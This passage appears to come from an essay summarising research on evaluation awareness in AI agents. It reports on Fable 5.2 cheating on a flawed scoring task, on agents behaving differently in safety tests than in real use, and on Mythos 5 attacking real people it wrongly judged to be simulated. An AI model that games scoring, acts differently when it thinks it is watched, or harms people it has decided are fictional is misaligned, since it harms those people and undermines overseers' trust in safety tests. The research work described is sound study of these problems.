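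The post calls these results very tentative, and an explicit announcement is a much stronger hint than an odd tool reply. But another observation in the post supports them. Fable 5.2 cheated only about 10 per cent of the time on average on a benchmark of such tempting environments, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an accidental flaw in its scoring. Its low rate on the benchmark may partly reflect an ability to recognise deliberate temptations.

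Suspicion can also make an agent look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, both in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

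Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the agents only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the test's correct objective raised their scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered their scores. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

This may explain why one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line says the benchmark measures behaviour, which is close to naming the objective. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tasks. But it suggests that testers should record both whether an agent suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for. It also means testers can't correct a safety score by assuming agents always behave better when they notice a test.

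In the AISI accident, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated the accident by rebuilding the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

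Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a harmful action in a simulated environment as important evidence even if the agent wrote that nothing there was real. An agent that deletes a guest's records because it has wrongly decided that the guest is fictional could make the same mistake in a real hotel.
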